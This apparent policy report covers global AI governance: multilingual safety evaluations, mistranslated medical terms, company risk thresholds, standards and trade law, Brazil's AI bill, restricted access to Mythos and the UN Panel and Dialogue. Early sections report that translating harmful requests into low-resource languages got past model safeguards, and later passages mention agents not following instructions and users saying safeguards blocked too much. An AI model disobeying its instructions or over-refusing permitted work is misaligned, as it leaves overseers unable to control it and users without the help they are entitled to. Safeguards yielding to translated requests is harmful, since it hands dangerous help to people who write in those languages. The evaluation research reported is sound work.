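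The pattern has appeared in Asia too. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a Singaporean challenge in which testers from nine countries attacked models in ten Asia-Pacific languages and succeeded more often than in English.

Korean is an exception. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the American company Scale AI and South Korea's safety institute, tested models on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. A panel of three AI judges found that models tended to give less harmful content in Korean than in English. When the testers stopped disguising the requests, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Models therefore seemed safer in Korean partly because the disguises worked better in English. Korean also has far more digital text than Chichewa, so the result is weak evidence about low-resource languages.

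### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Akinode and colleagues note that in 2023 researchers got around GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages such as Zulu. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models with 100 harmful prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, had weaker safeguards in the low-resource languages.

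Lee and colleagues repeated one of the older multilingual tests, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They found that the gap for low-resource languages had largely closed among the most capable models. The figures from Akinode and colleagues, in per cent of answers to harmful prompts, are less uniform:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
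|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 20.4 |

The gap in harmful answers between African languages and English halved from 7 percentage points in GPT-4o to 3.5 in GPT-5.2, because harmful answers became rarer in both. GPT-5.2 was still about 60 per cent more likely to give a harmful answer in an African language than in English.

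A model's price seems to matter as much as its age. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, gave harmful answers to standard prompts 2 per cent of the time in English and 47 per cent of the time when the prompts were translated into Chichewa. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same company, did so 2 per cent of the time in English and 3 per cent in Chichewa.

Free models can have the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that runs on modest hardware. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3 per cent) were unsafe when the same prompts were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did all the translating and scoring, so the exact figure is uncertain. A health ministry or a start-up with little money is more likely to build on a model like this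 than on the most expensive one, and would benefit little from progress in the most advanced models.

The best models also have gaps. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests how well models recognise harmful requests in ten African languages. GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, averaging only 54 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Developers often add a separate filter to screen what users and models write, but in *UbuntuGuard* (2026) such filters scored highest in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares seven models as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and finds that letting them reason for longer barely reduces the gap between languages. Newer models are already on sale, and some may do better.

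### A message about thrown-away water

Digital Watch records Rachel Sibande's example of a Malawian woman whose phrase for her waters breaking becomes "thrown away water" in English. Suppose she writes to a health assistant that translates her message into English, uses a language model to judge its urgency and write a reply, and then translates the reply back. The English translation is correct word for word, so nothing signals a mistake. The model checks for danger signs such as bleeding or broken waters, but finds only a remark about water. It replies politely, perhaps with advice on storing clean water, and the woman stays at home when she should be on her way to a clinic. A refusal test, which looks for harmful content, would count the exchange as safe because her request was innocent and the reply contains nothing forbidden.

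Midwives could help build a better test by listing the expressions women use for danger signs. Testers would then count how often the assistant tells women who use them to go to a clinic. The test would also need ordinary messages about water, because an assistant that treats every mention of water as an emergency would crowd the clinic with healthy people.

Sibande offered the example as an illustration and did not report a trial. A strong model that knows the user is pregnant might well guess what she means, or ask. But *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which tested five models on the same evidence in English and 16 other languages, found that comprehension tends to be lower in languages with fewer digital resources. The average loss was small, at 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an average does not distinguish missing a symptom from missing a greeting.

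The UN Panel's example of machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides" is real and involves Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to a summary of the Panel's preliminary report by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, machine translation also turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". A patient who believes a drip contains insecticides might refuse treatment, and a patient with gonorrhoea who is told they have diabetes could go on infecting others.

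These single cases do not show how often such errors occur or whether the newest models still make them. A hospital could find out for its own purposes at little cost by having a Tigrinya-speaking nurse check a few hundred standard sentences before anyone uses the software.

### From uneven answers to harm

None of these studies measured how many people were harmed. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people use a model in a given language, what they ask, and whether they act on the answers. A model that often fails in Igbo may do little damage if most Igbo speakers write to it in English, but even rare failures could do a great deal of damage if a national health service depends on the model.

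The two main kinds of failure also affect different people. Someone planning a fraud can use translation software to write in a language they do not speak, so weak safeguards in Chichewa endanger people in London as well as in Malawi. A model's misunderstandings mostly hurt the people who speak the language. The evidence on comprehension therefore supports the claim about absent countries better than the evidence on refusals does, although most of the tests were designed to measure refusals.

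Joining the institute network would not by itself correct either failure. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the network's three published joint exercises. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. In a later exercise on AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Kenyan researchers also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. This work added to what the network tests, but the institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya doing so in any of the three.

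Countries also don't need to be members of the network to produce good tests. MiJaBench came from a university in Brazil, which is not a member. Akinode and colleagues worked mainly from Montreal, with native speakers checking the translations. Such projects will continue to need money for computing and reviewers. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said in New Delhi that Masakhane is working on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. She added that even Kiswahili is spoken very differently in Nairobi and Mombasa. A model that passes a test in one city may therefore fail in the other.

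## How definitions and standards reach countries that did not write them

The summit declarations are not treaties, so no court can enforce them, even against governments that signed. Yet a hospital in Mombasa may well use a chatbot that an American company tested against its own list of dangers, and Kenya's parliament may one day regulate that chatbot using the European Union's definition of "high risk".

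Definitions and standards written elsewhere carry different degrees of force. Some impose legal duties, which a court or a trade tribunal can enforce. Others are de facto rules, which a country must follow in practice although no law obliges it to. A government that copies a foreign text because it finds it useful is under neither kind of pressure, and can change or drop the text later.

### Company thresholds and worldwide releases

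Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to set thresholds for the most severe threats, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Of the signatories that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists by region, only three are from the global majority: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai.

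Each company sets its own thresholds. The UK government suggested that the shared thresholds planned in Seoul could cover models that help someone acquire a biological weapon or that evade human oversight, but the Paris summit did not produce any shared thresholds.

A developer first describes a capability it would consider dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. It then tests the new model for that capability, sometimes with help from a safety institute. The developer releases the model if it stays below the threshold, and otherwise adds safeguards or holds it back. Separate versions for Zambia and Canada would cost money to build and maintain, so the developer usually offers the same version everywhere. A threshold set in San Francisco therefore affects what a user in Lusaka can get the model to do.

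Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, the UK's institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. A network security lecturer in Accra would presumably meet the same refusals as one in Boston, although the only governments Anthropic names as testers are those of the US and the UK.

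For a country with no developers of its own, these thresholds work as de facto rules. They are fairly weak, because a company can rewrite them and a government can still block the product or demand changes. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that, under the commitments, companies' safety frameworks are supposed to consider deployment contexts as well as a model's capabilities and safeguards. A health ministry in an absent country could therefore ask a signatory which countries and languages it considered, though the company has no duty to answer.

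### From the institutes' guidance to an ISO/IEC standard

The institute network's July 2026 guidance is also voluntary. It is meant for outside evaluators, such as companies, universities and non-profit groups that test models they did not build. AISI describes four parts: defining a test's purpose and choosing benchmarks that suit it; running and scoring the test so that others can compare the results; capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can; and keeping logs and finding errors.

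A tester in Dakar who wants comparable results has a reason to choose benchmarks that laboratories elsewhere already use, but few of those cover Wolof. The guidance also started from American practice, because it builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated tests. Singapore's institute published a companion paper that would suit a Senegalese clinic better, because it recommends testing whole systems under realistic conditions with representative data, instead of testing only the underlying model.

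The guidance could become an international standard through ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies. Their joint subcommittee on AI is called SC 42, and the American standards body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. The steps would be as follows:

1. ANSI or another national body proposes a project based on the guidance.
2. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve the project, and at least five of them name experts to work on it.
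3. The experts write drafts, often over two or three years, while national bodies send comments.
4. National bodies vote on the finished draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

No standards body appears to have proposed such a project so far.

Each country that participates in SC 42 has one vote. Participating members have included China, India, Singapore, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, so more African states have had a vote there than belong to the institute network. Other full members of ISO can also join. Some small and poor states have only a cheaper form of ISO membership, which carries no vote.

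Drafting is the harder problem, because experts settle most of the wording before the vote and a standards office with one AI specialist cannot follow a dozen drafts at once. A finished standard also would not contain everything a tester needs. In another companion paper, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but recommends withholding dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons and methods of defeating safeguards. A country that adopted the standard would get the procedure, but would have to write the most sensitive questions itself or ask for them from an institute that has them.

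An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary when published. A ministry may write it into a tender, or a regulator may accept it as evidence that a product is safe. It becomes a general legal duty only if the country's own parliament or regulator makes it one. Trade law can influence that decision.

### What trade law requires

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have applied the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade since 1995. The agreement is meant to stop regulations, standards and testing procedures from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, according to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014). Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a technical regulation, which is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics, must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it if they exist or are nearly complete.

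Suppose Ghana required hospital scanners with built-in AI to pass its own test, even though an ISO/IEC standard for such tests existed. A country that exports scanners could complain to the WTO, and a panel could rule that Ghana should have based its test on the ISO/IEC standard. This legal duty would apply even if no Ghanaian had helped write the standard.

The duty has exceptions. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* lets a member depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. It lists fundamental climatic or geographical factors and fundamental technological problems as reasons, but the words "for instance" leave room for others. Protecting health is a legitimate objective, so Ghana could argue that a test in English does little to protect patients who speak Twi. Article 12.4 adds that developing countries should not be expected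 to use standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

The article can also help a poorer country. In 2002 Peru used it against the European Union, which reserved the name "sardines" for a European species. An international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and held that the country bringing a complaint must show that the standard would have been effective and appropriate. In the scanner example, the exporting country would have to show this.

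Article 2.4 probably does not cover most of the AI that these countries use, because the agreement excludes services and an online chatbot is most naturally a service. A separate agreement covers services, but its provisions on standards are weaker. Article 2.4 would cover the AI inside goods such as scanners, cars and talking toys. WTO members have not settled how to treat downloaded software. Article 2.4 also does not apply to the requirements governments set for products they buy for their own use, so a health ministry can set its own language tests for a chatbot it buys without starting from an ISO/IEC text.

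The institute network's guidance would probably not count as an international standard either. Dalmia, in *‘RELEVANT’, ‘INTERNATIONAL’, AND ‘STANDARDS’ UNDER THE TECHNICAL BARRIERS TO TRADE AGREEMENT*, points out that the treaty does not define "relevant international standards", so WTO judges have had to interpret the term. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over labels on tinned tuna, the Appellate Body decided in 2012 that a group countries could join only by invitation was not an international standardising body. The institute network has no open procedure for joining, so its guidance would need to go through ISO/IEC, or a similarly open body, before it could have any force in trade law.

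Enforcement is also weak. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

### Laws that other parliaments copy

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way European rules spread beyond Europe. Sometimes companies apply a European rule worldwide because one set of procedures is cheaper than several, and sometimes foreign parliaments write similar laws. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, for example, closely follows the European one.

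The EU lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, which gives other countries a reason to copy its data protection law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no such arrangement, so a parliament that copies it gains a tested vocabulary but no easier access to the European market. Latin American governments have borrowed from it anyway. Chile's government introduced a bill in 2024 with four levels of risk, and Peru's regulations of 2025 separate prohibited uses of AI from high-risk ones.

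Brazil's bill, PL 2338, is the most prominent case, although Brazil had a draft before the EU did. That earlier draft, the Chamber of Deputies' bill PL 21/2020, set out general principles for AI, and the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists it among the proposals that senators considered with PL 2338. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338 in May 2023, after a commission of jurists had studied foreign approaches. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

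| Subject | EU AI Act | PL 2338, Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Include social scoring and predicting crimes from personality alone | Similar bans, plus autonomous weapons |
| High-risk uses | Include hiring and education | Much the same approach |
| Systemic risk | Tied to the most capable general-purpose models | Tied to significant effects on fundamental rights |
| Training data | Developer publishes a summary | Developer publishes a summary and pays rights holders |
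| Start of the high-risk rules | December 2027 and August 2028 | 730 days after publication |

The Brazilian bill's clearest borrowing from the European law is its system of risk levels. Vilela counts four in the bill (excessive, high, medium and low), which resemble the four that people usually count in the European law. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) also notes the similarity, and gives the example of software that files internal documents, which would face much lighter rules than software that selects job applicants. Companies would have to assess the likely effects of some high-risk systems on people before using them.

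Brazilian senators changed the list of bans. The bill prohibits autonomous weapons, according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*, whereas the EU's law does not cover military systems. The Brazilian bill also prohibits systems designed to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. The EU's original AI Act did not ban such systems, and the EU added a ban only in 2026, after the Brazilian text included one.

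The two texts use "systemic risk" to mean different things. In the European law, it is a risk that comes from a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities and can spread through the products built on it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

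The term was not in Pacheco's original bill. Senators added it in 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on their version. The Senate text defines it as possible adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social rights. The developer must make a preliminary assessment of whether its system carries such a risk, and the bill sets no computing threshold. A small model that millions of Brazilians depend on for welfare decisions could therefore qualify in Brazil but not under the European rules. The Brazilian definition covers more of the risks that arise in deployment, but the European one is easier to apply because a developer can count computing operations before anyone has used the model.

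The copyright rules in Brazil's AI bill go further than Europe's. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) explains that developers would have to pay rights holders for protected content used in training, at a price negotiated directly or collectively. Non-commercial research by universities, museums and libraries would be exempt. Only rights holders in Brazil, or in countries that protect Brazilians in return, could claim payment.

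Other changes came from a domestic bargain. Brasil de Fato reports that the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed several passages to get it through committee in December 2024. The government and opposition had been arguing over duties to protect information integrity and combat disinformation.

### Where the Brazilian bill stands

PL 2338 is not law. It reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and a special committee held 12 public hearings on it between May and September that year, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee's report by 9 June 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta put off the vote that day to seek an agreement with the Senate. By July, Congress had postponed the matter until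 after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to give his opinion and had not set a date for a vote. Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, according to The Rio Times, and TNOnline expected deputies to make changes. Deputies also have a narrower model to choose from in PL 762/2026, which concentrates on sectors where a mistake can cost lives, rights or essential services. *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) compares it with PL 2338. Congress is also considering separate rules for the public sector under PL 846/2026 (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

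The EU has delayed the part of its law that Brazil followed most closely. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. If the Chamber had passed the Senate text without changes in early 2025, most of Brazil's rules would have started in early 2027, several months before the first of the European duties that inspired them.

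Ribeiro does not seem to regard the European law as a settled model. He had travelled abroad to study other countries' approaches, but told a conference on 11 November that there were still no established models for drafting rules, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He wants rules that the authorities can update often. One disadvantage of copying a foreign law is that a parliament adopts the text as it stands at the time and has no say in later revisions to the original.

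Brazil's Congress can act faster on technology when it has a majority. On 3 December the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets by 311 votes to 160, Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026) reports. The bill resembles Europe's Digital Markets Act in placing special duties on very large platforms. But the European law imposes a standard list of duties, whereas the Brazilian competition authority would open a case against each company and decide which duties fit. Deputies also raised the number of conditions a company must meet before the authority can designate it, from four to six. The bill now goes to the Senate.

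### Governments that went their own way

"Bind" is too strong for most of this influence. Nobody penalised Brazil for leaving PL 2338 without a vote, and companies did not stay away. Diniz and Garcia Redondo cite OpenAI figures showing that Brazil is the third-largest user of ChatGPT, with about 215 million messages a day.

India has been just as free to choose its own approach. In guidelines published in November 2025, its government chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures for now rather than write a general AI law like the European Union's. India hosted the New Delhi summit three months later, and Indian organisations have since gained access to a restricted American model. The United States and the United Kingdom had also faced no visible penalty for refusing to sign the Paris statement.

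A government can also impose its own conditions on a worldwide product. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models. In response, Meta switched off some AI features in Brazil for a few weeks. The authority lifted the order by the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how it used their data and to make it easier for them to object.

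Meta had good reason to negotiate with Brazil, which has more than 200 million people. Malawi would have less leverage, because a company might find it cheaper to withdraw a feature there than to adapt it. Companies that export have even less choice. A Brazilian firm that sells hiring software in Portugal will have to follow the European high-risk rules once they apply, whatever the Chamber decides. This legal duty falls on the firm and covers only its European business.

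### Early access to restricted models

A country cannot refuse a foreign company's or government's decision to withhold a model from it, the way it can refuse to copy a law. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The organisations could use it to repair their own programs before attackers had a similar model. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI governance now depends partly on who gets early warning, who can evaluate a model and who has time to prepare.

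Rich countries were left out at first too. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access, and Japan and Australia asked for briefings, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely for the time being. But Anthropic agreed to brief leading finance ministries and central banks after the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20, asked it to. A central bank can learn from a briefing what kinds of flaws exist, but it still cannot scan its own software with the model.

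On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A software supplier with customers on several continents could easily meet that standard, but a small country's national power company could not.

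Goel, in *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, repeats the Financial Times' list of 14 countries that gained access in this round. India is the only global-majority country on the list, and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. The list includes no country from Africa or Latin America, and neither Kenya nor Singapore, though both belong to the institute network. It may be incomplete, since it came from unnamed sources and is shorter than Anthropic's own count.

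Ten days later, the American government showed that this access depended on its consent. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disputed the reasons but switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos could keep using the earlier preview.

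The US government lifted the order on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), the commerce secretary said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 became available worldwide again, but Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. No summit or standards body took part in these decisions, yet they applied immediately in every country where people used the models.

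Folha de S.Paulo's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) gives the best evidence of who was still excluded in September. Officials from seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, reported difficulty getting access to Mythos, and Folha found a similar situation with Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme. Two Brazilian officials said they had approached Anthropic and were told that the decision was up to its top management. Diplomats at Brazil's consulate in San Francisco made no progress either. Neither company answered Folha's questions.

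Siding with the United States had not given countries access to the unrestricted models. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador had all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The White House had promised members priority access to American technology, but ministers and agency heads from the four countries said they did not have the models. Brazil, which had stayed out of Pax Silica, had no less access.

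There is a reasonable case for a short list. Attackers could also use a model that finds software flaws for defenders, and each extra user increases the risk of a leak. Countries outside the programme also benefit when a large supplier repairs software that they use. Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many more countries, and says it intends to widen the programme's geographical reach much further. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists through "trusted access" programmes, but does not name their countries.

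The repairs can themselves endanger countries that install them late. Once a supplier publishes an update, attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw, then exploit that flaw against anyone who has not yet updated. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university Insper, told Folha that this takes days, and in many cases only hours. Organisations with access to the best models are publishing record numbers of updates, so a hospital with one technician has to install more of them in less time.

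Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* reports that the International Monetary Fund has warned that emerging and developing countries may be disproportionately exposed to these threats. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said advanced economies would have to find a way to help the developing world defend itself, because attackers will use any large weakness in a connected financial system. She also told governments to budget for the cost of patching.

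## Forums open to every state: the United Nations and WAICO

A government needs an invitation to attend an AI summit, to join the institute network or to use a restricted model such as Mythos. Since 2025, governments have also created bodies that are open to all countries. Every UN member state can attend the UN Dialogue, experts from any country could apply to join the UN Panel, and any state can ask to join WAICO. Taking part gives a country influence only if its delegates can affect what the body produces and companies and powerful governments then take notice of it.

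### How the UN chose its Panel

IISD traces the Panel to an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on technology, governments adopted that body's idea of an independent scientific panel. The General Assembly founded the Panel by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on that resolution, which also set the terms of the UN Dialogue, so a Latin American state helped shape both.

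The Panel publishes a yearly review of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It sets out what the evidence supports and where scientists disagree, but does not tell governments which policies to adopt. More than 2,600 people applied to join, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so governments could not replace individual names.

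The table sorts the members named in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) by UN regional group. The Western group includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States.

| UN regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
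| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |

Under the UN's grouping of developing economies, 21 of the Panel's 40 members come from the global majority, or 18 without the two Chinese members and the Singaporean. This share is much larger than on the International AI Safety Report's writing team, where one writer in 33 works at a global-majority institution. The counts are not quite comparable, because the Panel lists members by nationality, not workplace. Hoda Heidari, listed for Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and Rita Orji, listed for Nigeria, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada. The Western group has 15 per cent of UN member states but 38 per cent of the Panel's seats, while Africa has 28 per cent of the states and 20 per cent of the seats.

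The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, so governments seeking a second opinion on AI risk will get it partly from the same scientist.

The Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

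This objection applies poorly to the Panel, whose members can publish findings but cannot regulate anyone. Two of them are American. The vote was also less one-sided than it looks, because 72 member states did not take part. Ukraine supported the Panel and abstained only because of the Russian member's reported links to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the UN's main coalition of developing countries), regretted that there had been a vote at all.

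### What the Panel has concluded so far

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The Panel mainly warns that governments need evidence to make good rules, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. It cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

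Outsiders have few ways to check the safety of frontier models, because the companies that build them also design most of the tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. National income is therefore an imperfect guide to which states are insiders. Neither Belgium nor Zambia, for example, has much chance of inspecting an unreleased American model on its own, despite their very different incomes.

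On development, the Panel concluded that access to AI does not bring equal benefits. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because an existing care network made sure patients were then treated. A country that bought the same software but lacked the clinics would detect the disease but leave most patients untreated.

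The Panel therefore describes the divide between countries as a gap in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. It mentions several ways to narrow the gap, including national and regional safety institutes, technical experts on loan to regulators, and a Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed. It also discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that uses one can keep patients' data in the country, and the developer cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But anyone can also remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot see or stop any misuse that follows.

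The Panel works from existing research and cannot easily make up for its gaps. It acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so cases such as the mistranslated Tigrinya medical terms are valuable but scarce. Member states could pay for studies in their own hospitals and labour markets for the Panel to cite. This may influence its reports more than having a compatriot among the 40 members, since they do not represent their governments.

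### The first UN Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate to discuss international cooperation, share good practice, and help AI contribute to the UN's development goals. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, two small countries without a leading AI developer.

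The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew delegations from 163 countries and some 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), overstates the attendance by describing the dialogue as the first AI forum at which all 193 member states sat at the same table. Still, nearly twice as many countries attended as signed in New Delhi. But three-minute statements from every delegation would have filled more than eight hours of the two-day meeting, leaving little time for replies.

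Much of the Dialogue's substance came from written submissions sent beforehand. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners sent more than 1,500 over six months. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of contributor, according to Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The submissions showed disagreement within countries as well as between them. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Given where the submissions came from, many of the organisations that put safety first must have been African or Asian, although diplomats often present the global majority as wanting development and rich countries as wanting safety. A minister who asks only for data centres and training may not speak for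 the country's researchers and rights groups.

The Dialogue did not produce a declaration for governments to sign. The co-chairs wrote a summary, in which they saw agreement emerging on four points. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI can help development if governments weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone"
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI
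- human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

A summary of this kind has an advantage over the New Delhi declaration, since nobody has to remove a word such as "safety" to win a signature. On the other hand, nobody has agreed to do anything. The second point describes the global majority's situation accurately, but it names no country that will pay to change it. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for financing and measurable progress. (The South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.)

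In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions write that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that groups outside government had few chances to talk to governments directly. They ask the organisers to help participants, especially those from the global majority, get visas. This help will matter more at the next session, in New York in May 2027, because participants will need visas from the American government, which opposes the whole process.

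The Dialogue may end after its next session. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly has so far authorised only one more, although the Panel has a three-year term. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue.

### Whether a forum without power is worth attending

Aneja and Gupta welcome the open consultations but doubt they will change much. The UN can bring people together and give weight to their concerns, but it has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations for companies or states. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, so another forum for describing them adds little. They also criticise the Dialogue for seldom identifying who is responsible, whether a company that builds a harmful system or a government that uses one for surveillance.

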